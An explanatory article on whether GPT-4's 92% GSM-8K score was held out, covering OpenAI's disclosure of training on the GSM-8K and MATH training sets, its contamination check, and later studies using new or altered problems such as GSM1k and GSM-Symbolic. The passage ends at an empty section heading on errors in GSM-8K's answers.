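# GPT-4's 92% score on GSM-8K and its training on the GSM-8K and MATH training sets

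## What did OpenAI disclose about GSM-8K, MATH and GPT-4's training?

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, on 14 March 2023. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives its score on GSM-8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, as 92.0%. It also discloses that OpenAI included part of GSM-8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, along with data from the training set of MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. A benchmark's training set is the part its makers publish for models to learn from. The 92.0% score is on the separate test set, and OpenAI reported that it had searched the training data for GSM-8K's test questions and that the test set was not there.

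### The two benchmarks

OpenAI created GSM-8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes the dataset as about 8,500 word problems, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Freelancers wrote the first thousand, and OpenAI then expanded the set with workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Writers could start from questions generated by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, or invent their own. Other workers then solved every problem again, and OpenAI fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a second round of checks on a smaller sample, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreements, so the highest achievable test score is probably a little below 100%.

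Each problem takes between two and eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, includes a short example from the training set. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells in the two months together. The solution runs:

- clips sold in May: 48 / 2 = 24
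- clips sold in April and May: 48 + 24 = 72

The answer is 72. Because this problem is in the training set, GPT-4's training data may have included it along with its solution. The test problems involve other people and quantities but require the same arithmetic and the same kind of careful reading.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a dataset from the University of California, Berkeley. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, and each has a worked solution. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the full test. The problems are hard for people too. Among university students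 given 20 test problems, an hour and no calculator, one who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

### Why a benchmark has two parts

A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Benchmark makers therefore reserve some questions for scoring, and a score on questions absent from the model's training data is called a held-out result. Reserving questions helps only if they differ from the training questions in more than names and numbers, since otherwise a model could fill in a memorized pattern. Cobbe and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their writers not to reuse settings or templates, and by measuring how similar the problems were so they could warn writers who repeated themselves.

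Training a model on a benchmark's training set doesn't break any rules. Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on the GSM-8K training set, and Hendrycks and colleagues offered the worked solutions in MATH as material for teaching models. But this training changes what a score measures, and researchers have long distinguished between two ways of preparing a model for a test.

In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give but don't change its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its skill must carry over from the rest of its training, which is what "few-shot transfer" means. OpenAI gave GPT-4 five examples on GSM-8K and used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its steps before the answer.

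In benchmark-specific tuning, the developer changes the model's parameters by training it on the benchmark's training set, often in several passes, before running the test. The model has then been trained on thousands of problems by the same writers, in the same format and at the same level as the test problems. Hendrycks and colleagues measured both approaches on MATH with GPT-3. A version with 13 billion parameters scored 3.0% with few-shot prompting and 5.6% after tuning. The tuned model slightly outscored a version more than 13 times its size, which got 5.2% with few-shot prompting. These scores are all low, and GPT-4 is a far stronger model, so the size of the gap does not apply to it. But the results show why a table of scores needs to state which method produced each one.

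### Where the disclosure appears

OpenAI disclosed the information in the main text, footnote 6 and Appendix E of the GPT-4 technical report. In the main text, it wrote that it had used few-shot prompting for all of the academic benchmarks. In the footnote to that sentence, it added that it had included part of the GSM-8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining mix, the text on which the model first learns to predict the next word. It also mentioned the chain-of-thought prompting there and referred the reader to Appendix E.

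Table 2 lists the score in a column that OpenAI labelled as few-shot evaluation, next to the best results of other models. An asterisk marks the 92.0%, and the caption repeats the substance of the footnote. The few-shot label accurately describes the prompt, but without the asterisk it would suggest that GPT-4 knew GSM-8K only from the prompt's five examples.

Appendix E contains nearly everything OpenAI has said on the subject. OpenAI said it included data from the MATH and GSM-8K training sets to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, and that this data was a "tiny fraction" of the overall training budget. It held back part of the two training sets, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen any particular training problem. The appendix also mentions the substring check, which searched for test questions by looking for matching 50-character pieces. OpenAI recommended reading the GSM-8K score as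 "in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning".

That recommendation is candid, and it means the 92% cannot be read as a clean few-shot result. It is also imprecise, because OpenAI named the two ends of a range but did not say where between them GPT-4 falls.

The report discloses GPT-4's training on MATH only in Appendix E, under a heading that names GSM-8K alone. Footnote 6 and the caption also name only GSM-8K, and Table 2 has no MATH score that could carry a caveat. The omission matters mostly for other people who test GPT-4 on MATH, because their scores need the same caveat and they could read the report's entire main text without learning about it.

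OpenAI treated GSM-8K differently from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that many research groups contributed for testing language models. In footnote 5, just before the note on GSM-8K, OpenAI wrote that its contamination check had found portions of BIG-bench inadvertently included in the training data, and that it had left BIG-bench out of its results. It kept GSM-8K in the table with an asterisk, although it had deliberately trained on GSM-8K problems. The two decisions are consistent if the kind of material is what matters. The contamination check looked for test data, and a score on test questions that the model has already seen is worth very little. GSM-8K's training problems are meant for training, and a score on its separate test questions is still informative, though less so than a few-shot label implies.

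### What readers saw on launch day

The technical report was public from the start. On 14 March 2023, the software developer Simon Willison linked to the 98-page file in a blog note, *GPT-4 Technical Report (PDF)*, and recommended its appendices for their examples of prompt engineering and harmful outputs.

The text of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, contains neither the 92.0% nor the caveat. OpenAI said there that the training data included "correct and incorrect solutions to math problems", but any large sample of the internet would include these, and the description doesn't indicate that a benchmark's training set was used. OpenAI also said it had done no specific training for the exams on which it tested GPT-4, but this referred to exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, and not to GSM-8K. On machine-learning benchmarks, OpenAI warned that some of the leading rival systems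 might include "benchmark-specific crafting". Readers had to consult the technical report to learn about GPT-4's own exposure to benchmark data.

The announcement has no caveat about GPT-4's training on GSM-8K and MATH. One footnote mentions four examples from a training set, but these were included in the prompt for an image benchmark, which is ordinary few-shot prompting. OpenAI's separate product page, also titled *GPT-4*, gave only two test results on launch day, the model's percentiles on the bar exam and in the Biology Olympiad.

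### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI did not say how many problems it used. The number is at most about 15,000, the combined size of the two training sets, but "part of the training set" could mean a tenth of GSM-8K's training problems or nearly all of them.

OpenAI also did not say how many times GPT-4 trained on them, and "tiny fraction" could describe either light or very heavy exposure. Cobbe and colleagues capped their models' samples at 400 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. If every GSM-8K training problem were that long, the training set would total about three million tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens. One pass over the training set would be 0.001% of that, and a hundred passes would be 0.1%. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, which was presumably larger.

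The number of times GPT-4 saw the GSM-8K training problems could have affected its score. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on GSM-8K for up to 100 passes, the share of test problems it solved at the first attempt kept rising more or less throughout. But that model was fine-tuned on GSM-8K alone, and the same problems may well have a weaker effect when scattered through a huge pretraining mix.

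An earlier result also suggests that most of GPT-4's GSM-8K score came from training on material other than the GSM-8K and MATH training sets. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on all of GSM-8K's training problems, and estimated that it would probably need at least 100 times as much training data to reach 80%. GPT-4 scored 92% after training on at most the same problems, plus whatever it used from MATH. The comparison is rough because a stronger model may learn more from each example.

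Training one model with the training problems and one without, then testing both, would show how much the problems added to the score. OpenAI published no results from such a comparison. A second full-size GPT-4 would have been very expensive, but OpenAI had smaller models. Its launch announcement described predicting GPT-4's pass rate on part of a programming benchmark from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. A pair of such models might have given at least a rough estimate for GSM-8K, unless they were too weak at arithmetic for any difference to show.

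OpenAI could have compared GPT-4's scores on the training problems it had included and those it had held back. This would have taken less compute than training a second model without GSM-8K data and comparing the two models. A clearly higher score on the included problems would have shown that GPT-4 was remembering particular problems. Only the comparison between two models could have measured how much practice on GSM-8K's style and format had also helped with problems the model had never seen. The technical report includes neither comparison.

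## Was the 92% a held-out result, and was it comparable with other scores?

Without those comparisons, readers have to judge the 92.0% from OpenAI's search for leaked test questions and from the table that compares GPT-4 with other systems. The search bears on whether the score is a held-out result. The table raises the separate question of whether the scores are comparable, because a model can be tested on questions that weren't in its training data and still have been better prepared for them than the other systems were.

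### The search for leaked questions

OpenAI used a substring check, which treats each test question as follows:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the question and from the training text, leaving only letters and digits.
2. Pick three 50-character pieces of the question at random, or take the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Search the training text for each piece. If any of them appears there exactly, count the question as contaminated.

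The check ignores spacing and punctuation, but a single different letter or digit breaks a match. Take an invented problem: Maya picks 18 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. She gives 9 apples to her neighbour. How many apples does Maya have left? Without spaces and symbols, it becomes a string of 106 characters:

`Mayapicks18applesonMondayandtwiceasmanyonTuesdayShegives9applestoherneighbourHowmanyapplesdoesMayahaveleft`

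A 50-character piece can start at any of 57 places in this string. If the training data contains a copy in which Maya gives away 5 apples instead of 9, only 7 of the 57 possible pieces avoid the changed digit, because it is near the middle. The chance that all three random pieces include it is about (50/57)³, or two-thirds, so the check would usually miss the copy. Changing only the 18 would rarely hide the copy, since most pieces start after that number. But if the copy replaces Maya with Nina and changes both numbers, the longest unchanged stretch is 45 characters. No 50-character piece can then match, so the check is certain to miss the copy, even though its solution has the same steps.

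OpenAI ran the check on 1,000 randomly chosen GSM-8K questions and reported matches for about 1% of them. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), a study of benchmark contamination, reports that the full test set has 1,319 questions. The sample therefore covered about three-quarters of the test set, with a sampling error of roughly 0.3 percentage points either way. Over the whole test set, 1% would be about 13 questions.

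This seems to conflict with Appendix E, where OpenAI cited the same check as verifying that the test set was not in the training data. The two statements are compatible if Appendix E refers to the test set as a whole. If OpenAI's data had included a copy of the file, nearly every question would have matched. A match rate of 1% suggests a few stray copies, or coincidence. Coincidence is quite plausible because a stock question such as "What is the total amount of money that she spent on all of the items?" has 54 characters after stripping, enough to produce a match on its own, and OpenAI had deliberately added training problems from the same pool of writers. OpenAI acknowledged that its method can produce both false positives and false negatives.

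For the two benchmarks with the most matches, OpenAI also reported how GPT-4 did on unmatched questions. For GSM-8K there is only a dash in that column. The possible effect is easy to bound, though. Suppose GPT-4 answered every matched question correctly, and only because it had seen the answer:

- Counting those questions as wrong gives 92.0 − 1.0 = 91.0%.
- Removing them from the test gives (92.0 − 1.0) / 99.0 = 91.9%.

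So the leaks that the check could detect hardly affect the score. The bound doesn't cover reworded copies, and the check could miss any number of those. For the score without leaks to be 80%, the check would have to have missed copies of about 160 test questions, and GPT-4 would have to have been unable to solve any of those questions without seeing the copies in training.

### Reworded test questions

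Soon after the launch, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the check "superficial and sloppy" in a blog post, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), and pointed out that it would miss a test problem with the names and numbers changed. They recommended measuring distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, because a reworded copy would lie close to its original. They conceded that nobody has an objective answer to how similar is too similar. Their post is about professional exams and coding problems and does not mention GSM-8K, but the criticism also applies to the check behind the 92.0%, since OpenAI used much the same method for its academic benchmarks.

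Later that year, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much training on reworded test questions could inflate a model's score. They had a language model reword benchmark questions without changing the meaning, and discarded any version that an overlap check could still catch. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the reworded questions. The models learned the test without becoming good at mathematics. On GSM-8K, the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, above GPT-4's score, and the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 14.6% to 86.7%.

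This was a deliberate worst case, because the models trained directly on reworded test questions. It shows that severe contamination can escape a substring check, but not whether GPT-4 had any. The dates make large-scale leakage from the web unlikely. OpenAI published GSM-8K in October 2021, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the cutoff for GPT-4's training data at September 2021. OpenAI included a small amount of later text, but people had little time to post reworded copies that could end up in the bulk of the data.

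A likelier source of near-copies is the GSM-8K training set itself. Yang and colleagues found a test problem about Emil, who is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's, and the question asks for the sum of the father's and brother's ages now. Another GSM-8K problem has Diane, aged 16, who at 30 will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. The solutions follow the same steps:

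- Emil's family: 48 + 12 = 60 in five years' time, so 60 − 2 × 5 = 50 now.
- Diane's companions: 60 + 15 = 75 in fourteen years' time, so 75 − 2 × 14 = 47 now.

Whether training on Diane's problem contaminates Emil's depends on how contamination is defined, and Yang and colleagues left the question open. They gave no count of such pairs in GSM-8K. In MATH, they found that 79 test problems, or 1.6% of the test set, had a reworded counterpart in the training set. One test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and its counterpart asks how many are divisible by 11. Some of this overlap affects any test of GPT-4 on MATH, and how much depends on which training problems OpenAI held back.

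Yang and colleagues proposed a stricter check that uses an embedding search to find the training items most similar to each test question, then a strong language model to identify any that are rewordings. Developers have since adopted similar layered checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM-8K questions, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. OpenAI has not published a check of this kind for GPT-4 and GSM-8K. GPT-4 had seen questions much like those in the test, but on the available evidence the 92.0% is very probably a held-out result, to within about a point, in the sense that the model had not seen the test questions themselves.

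### What OpenAI compared the score with

The technical report lists four GSM-8K scores in one row:

| System | Score | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0%* | Few-shot, 5 examples, chain-of-thought |
| GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model | 57.1% | Few-shot, 5 examples |
| Minerva, Google's mathematics model | 58.8% | Best external language model, few-shot, 8 examples |
| Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, with extra training and reranking | 87.3% | Best external model, including benchmark-specific tuning |

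Going by the table's columns, GPT-4 leads the best outside few-shot result by 33 points and GPT-3.5 by a similar margin. At least three things could have contributed to these leads.

GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5 and beat it on every benchmark in the table, including those for which OpenAI disclosed no comparable use of training sets. Its largest gain was 34.9 points on GSM-8K, followed by 18.9 points on HumanEval, a programming test. The size of the GSM-8K gain could be a sign that training on the GSM-8K training set helped, but ordinary improvements also produce larger gains on problems with several steps. If a problem takes five steps and a model must get each one right, raising its reliability per step from 89.4% to 98.3% raises its score from about 57% to about 92%.

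Prompting may explain some of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. OpenAI listed chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, and writing out the steps helps most on multi-step problems like these. Prompting explains less of the lead over Minerva, which also wrote out its solutions.

OpenAI did not say whether GPT-3.5 had also trained on GSM-8K problems, so even in a comparison of OpenAI's own two models, the published figures cannot separate the effect of training data from the other causes.

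DeepMind fine-tuned Chinchilla on worked solutions, trained it further with reinforcement learning and used another model to choose among its sampled answers. GPT-4 still scored higher than this tuned system, but by 4.7 points, compared with 33 in the few-shot comparison. OpenAI placed GPT-4 between few-shot transfer and full tuning, so a fair description of its lead has to mention both figures.

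### How rivals relabelled the score

Competitors soon reported the 92.0% with a different label. Google's *Gemini* (2023), which introduced the Gemini models, labels GPT-4's score "SFT & 5-shot CoT" in its results table. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on worked examples, and CoT stands for chain-of-thought. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) uses nearly the same label, "SFT, 5-shot CoT", and credits the GPT scores to OpenAI's technical report in a footnote.

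OpenAI's report does not describe the score the way its rivals' label does. OpenAI said it mixed the training problems into pretraining and ran its academic benchmarks on the base model, before the later training that turned GPT-4 into an assistant. Readers can tell from the rivals' label that GPT-4 had trained on benchmark data, which they can't tell from the plain few-shot label. But the rivals' label also implies that GPT-4 was fully tuned for the benchmark, while OpenAI claimed only that the score fell somewhere between few-shot performance and full tuning.

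Google and Anthropic were not especially strict with their own results. The text of the Gemini paper compares Gemini Ultra's 94.4% with GPT-4's 92% and attributes both to the same prompting technique, but the paper's table lists different methods for the two. Gemini Ultra's score came from sampling 32 answers to each question and taking the most common one. Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude 3 Opus with no examples in the prompt. Neither company stated in its table whether its own models had trained on GSM-8K's training set.

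Google provided evidence that small amounts of benchmark data can matter. Gemini Ultra's reported score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was 87.8%, and it reached 96.0% after a hundred extra training steps on web extracts corresponding to the HellaSwag training set. The first score used a prompt with ten examples and the second a prompt with one, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of the extra training. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's phrase "tiny fraction" offers little reassurance about the effect on GPT-4's score.

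### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) make the most developed argument about such comparisons in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish training on test data, which everyone agrees is wrong, from "training on the test task", which means using any knowledge about a test when preparing a model for it. They consider the latter legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it.

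They tested 56 open base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power spent on pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power. On GSM-8K it was 19 percentage points.

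Next they fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and tested them again. The advantage fell to half a point, which was not statistically significant. They also fine-tuned copies of the older models on such problems and left the originals alone. This created a 22-point gap between models that had been equal, and the gap nearly closed when they fine-tuned both groups further.

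Even after this much fine-tuning, models with more pretraining compute scored higher, and scores tracked compute more closely than before. This suggests that the fine-tuning didn't simply hide real differences between models. Newer models did lose their advantage over older ones with the same compute.

GPT-4 was not among the 56 models, so we can't subtract 19 points from its score. Most of the open models had far more room to improve than a model near the top of the scale. A model that has learned to solve grade-school problems from practice problems also has a real skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on practice problems to altitude training, which athletes came to regard as an excellent way to train after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Their argument undermines GPT-4's ranking more than its 92.0% score. A fair comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Minerva would give all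 three the same practice first, and OpenAI's table includes no such comparison.

### Did other developers do the same?

In OpenAI's defence, other developers also trained on these problems. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Chinese open models, tests for this by measuring a model's loss on GSM-8K text, which is lower the better the model predicts each next token. A model that has seen neither the training nor the test problems should predict both about equally well, because they are of the same kind. Qwen-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a loss of 0.78 on the training set and 1.33 on the test set. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. Qwen-7B's perplexity was about 2.2 on the training problems and 3.8 on the test problems, which is strong evidence that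 it had trained on the former. The report also shows a smaller gap for InternLM2's own 7-billion-parameter model, with losses of 1.14 on the training set and 1.48 on the test set.

The test can miss a model that has seen both sets, because such a model may show no gap. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this problem by also measuring how much worse a model predicts reworded versions of the problems. They examined 31 open models and concluded that about half may have benefited from mathematics training sets. A Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters correctly completed every five-token sequence they tested in 223 GSM-8K training examples.

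Xu and colleagues cite GPT-4 as an example of a model trained on benchmark training data. They consider the practice acceptable but object when developers don't document it, because comparisons are then unfair to models without that training. OpenAI documented it better than many developers, though it didn't give the amounts of data. Researchers may even treat such training as the normal starting point. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, for example, used a "clean" model that had already trained on 660 GSM-8K training problems, and counted only the model that went on to train on test questions as contaminated. GPT-4 is therefore an ordinary case, though that doesn't make the few-shot column in OpenAI's table any fairer.

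### Overstating the exposure

Some accounts err in the other direction and credit GPT-4 with more exposure than OpenAI disclosed. Ameya Prabhu, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, submitted GPT-4 to a public database of contaminated models and benchmarks. Prabhu wrote in the submission, *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4*, that the GSM-8K and MATH training sets were contaminated and that he was "assuming 100%" because OpenAI had given no numbers. The true figure must be below 100%, because OpenAI had held back a portion of the data.

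Assuming the worst is defensible for a database meant to warn people, but a figure of 100% beside the name GSM-8K is easy to misread. Prabhu's submission also lists GSM-8K among the contaminated evaluation datasets, based on the substring check. A reader who merges the two entries could conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the entire test set. OpenAI reported that it deliberately included an unstated share of the training set in GPT-4's training data, and that it found matches for about 1% of the test questions.

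## How did GPT-4 do on new problems of the same kind?

The substring check could miss reworded test questions. A test on new problems can detect the effect of leaked questions without anyone having to find them. If leaked questions had raised GPT-4's GSM-8K score, it should do worse on similar problems that it cannot have seen. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, spent about $180,000 on a set of such problems, called GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI made the set and how GPT-4 and about 60 other models did on it.

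### How Scale AI made GSM1k

People wrote all the problems, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM-8K problems and had to invent a new one that took a given number of steps. Scale AI forbade paraphrases and warned that it might remove anyone who used a chatbot. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the solver must find the selling price. Lee needs a profit of $24 / 6 = $4 per share, so the answer is $44.

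Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, Scale AI dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM-8K, leaving 1,205 problems.

The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways:

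- Nineteen people looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM-8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.83% of the time in 1,205 attempts, against 20% by chance.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM-8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people the difference could be luck, but if anything the new problems are slightly easier.
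- Two models too old to have trained on GSM-8K did about equally well on both sets. This is weak evidence, since one of them, the largest version of GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either.

### GPT-4's result

GPT-4 scored slightly higher on GSM1k, a set of new problems, than on GSM-8K. When its prompt included five examples from the GSM-8K training set, it scored 92.3% on GSM1k and 91.1% on GSM-8K. When the examples came from elsewhere, it scored 92.7% and 91.9%.

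The standard error of the first difference is

√(0.911 × 0.089 / 1,319 + 0.923 × 0.077 / 1,205) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. Subtracting the new score from the old gives −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −3.4 to +1.0. If the two sets are equally hard, the result therefore still allows the GSM-8K score to be inflated by about one point. That is 13 questions, roughly what OpenAI's 1% match rate implies for the whole test set. It rules out a leak large enough to have raised the score from 80%. If GSM1k is a point easier for GPT-4, the possible inflation rises to two points.

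The scores themselves are less reliable than the difference between them. A program marked the answers by taking the last number in each response, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could count as wrong. Scale AI had people read the responses instead for its public leaderboard, which is described in *Math*. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.4% on GSM1k under automatic marking and 95.2% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't list the original GPT-4, but a preview version of its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 95.1%.

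### Which models did worse on the new problems?

Several smaller models' scores dropped much more than GPT-4's could have. The table gives scores with the first prompt, and its last column gives the drop with the other prompt. Zhang and colleagues calculated the drops before rounding the scores.

| Model | GSM-8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
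| GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| phi-2 (Microsoft) | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B, a mathematics model | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat (01.AI) | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |

These drops show that the method can detect inflated scores, which makes GPT-4's result more informative. But some of the drops depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt changed, most of Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop disappeared, while the drop for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 points to 3.5.

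Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models' scores did not drop. Their developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. If they are right, GPT-4's result is good evidence that leaks didn't inflate its score, but weaker evidence that there were no leaks, because a model gains little from memorizing a problem it can already solve.

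Leaks don't fully explain the drops in the weaker models either. Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM-8K test set, as a sign of whether the model had trained on it. Models with larger drops tended to give the text a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM-8K examples, gave it a high probability and had almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar data, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM-8K score. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, adds that a drop could come from the old and new problem sets being imperfectly matched. It proposes checking whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart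 by superficial features alone.

### What GSM1k leaves open

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API between April and July 2024, while OpenAI's 92.0% was the 2023 base model's score. Later training probably wouldn't have erased answers that the base model had memorized, but it could have made GPT-4 better at new problems and closed a gap between the base model's scores on GSM-8K and on new problems.

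GSM1k also can't show whether OpenAI's comparison with other systems was fair. Its writers deliberately imitated GSM-8K, so a model that had learned GSM-8K's style from the training set would do better on both sets. Changing the examples in the prompt doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Such training could have raised GPT-4's scores on the old and new problems by the same several points, leaving no gap between them.

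The test worked because the problems were secret. Scale AI published only 50 of them at first, and Zhang and colleagues promised to release the rest when three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. The set is now public as Scale AI's *gsm1k* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One file there dates from about March 2025, but the company may have made the repository public later.

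The release of GSM1k doesn't affect GPT-4's result from 2024, but newer models may have trained on it. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2–7% for the SDAR-Chat models, which score up to 88.4% on GSM-8K. It treats GSM1k as certain to be absent from training data, which is no longer a safe assumption. If SDAR-Chat had seen some of the new problems, the measured drops would be too small.

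### Changing the numbers in MATH problems

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) altered existing problems instead of commissioning new ones. They turned MATH test problems into short programs that pick new values and compute the new answer. One problem is to find the probability that the two E's are not adjacent when someone shuffles the letters of SIXTEEN. For a word of n letters with two E's, the answer is (n − 2)/n, which gives 5/7 for SIXTEEN and 4/5 for a word of ten letters. GPT-4 solved the original and one of the three new versions.

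GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems, or 26.0%. It solved 541, or 10.8%, in the original and all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues call this 58% relative drop the "reasoning gap" and interpret it as a measure of memorization. GPT-4's gap was the smallest of any model they tested. They couldn't vary 239 of the 1,299 problems whose originals GPT-4 solved. It solved every version of 302 of the other 1,060.

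This looks much worse than the GSM1k result, partly because the scoring is strict. A model that had memorized nothing and solved any given version 75% of the time would have a gap of 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. But random errors can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was already close to its final size with one new version, when such a model would have a gap of only 25%.

Some new versions were also harder than the originals, or faulty. One original problem involves two spinners with numbers no higher than 9. The program that generates new versions can put numbers in the tens of thousands on the first spinner, and can add sections to it while the question still refers to four sections. GPT-4 answered "no solution" to all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues took this to mean that its correct answer to the original was spurious, but "no solution" is a reasonable reply to a question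 that contradicts itself. They also didn't use chain-of-thought prompting, and acknowledged that better prompting would probably narrow the gap. Memorization of MATH may explain part of the gap, but the 58% doesn't measure how much.

### Changing the numbers in GSM-8K problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM-8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They didn't test GPT-4, but GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and an average of 94.9% on the new versions. Many smaller models fell further. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, went from 88.0% to 82.1%. They suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops and argued that language models imitate solutions from their training data rather than reason.

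The statistical evidence for a general decline was weak. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. A 95% interval around GPT-4o's score runs from about 89% to 98%, and its scores on the 50 new sets ranged from about 91% to 98%. They also found that a published template used larger numbers than the original question, and estimated that this alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, through arithmetic mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that models are almost perfect at sums of this size, but conceded that their own results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

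*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others. Only 8 models' scores changed significantly. The new versions of the questions contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect for 4 of the 8 models.

GPT-4o did much worse, scoring 63.1%, when Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses meant to be irrelevant. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

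*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication on the forum LessWrong, suggests that ambiguous wording caused most of this fall. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released these problems, so the replication used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o and two Claude models again did much worse. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the added clauses as irrelevant, and scores on those problems fell by at most 2 points, which could be chance. The filter may have kept the easiest problems, and the two models that checked the clauses often disagreed about which were ambiguous. Still, the 63.1% is poor evidence that GPT-4o had merely memorized GSM-8K.

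### Errors in GSM-8K's own answers

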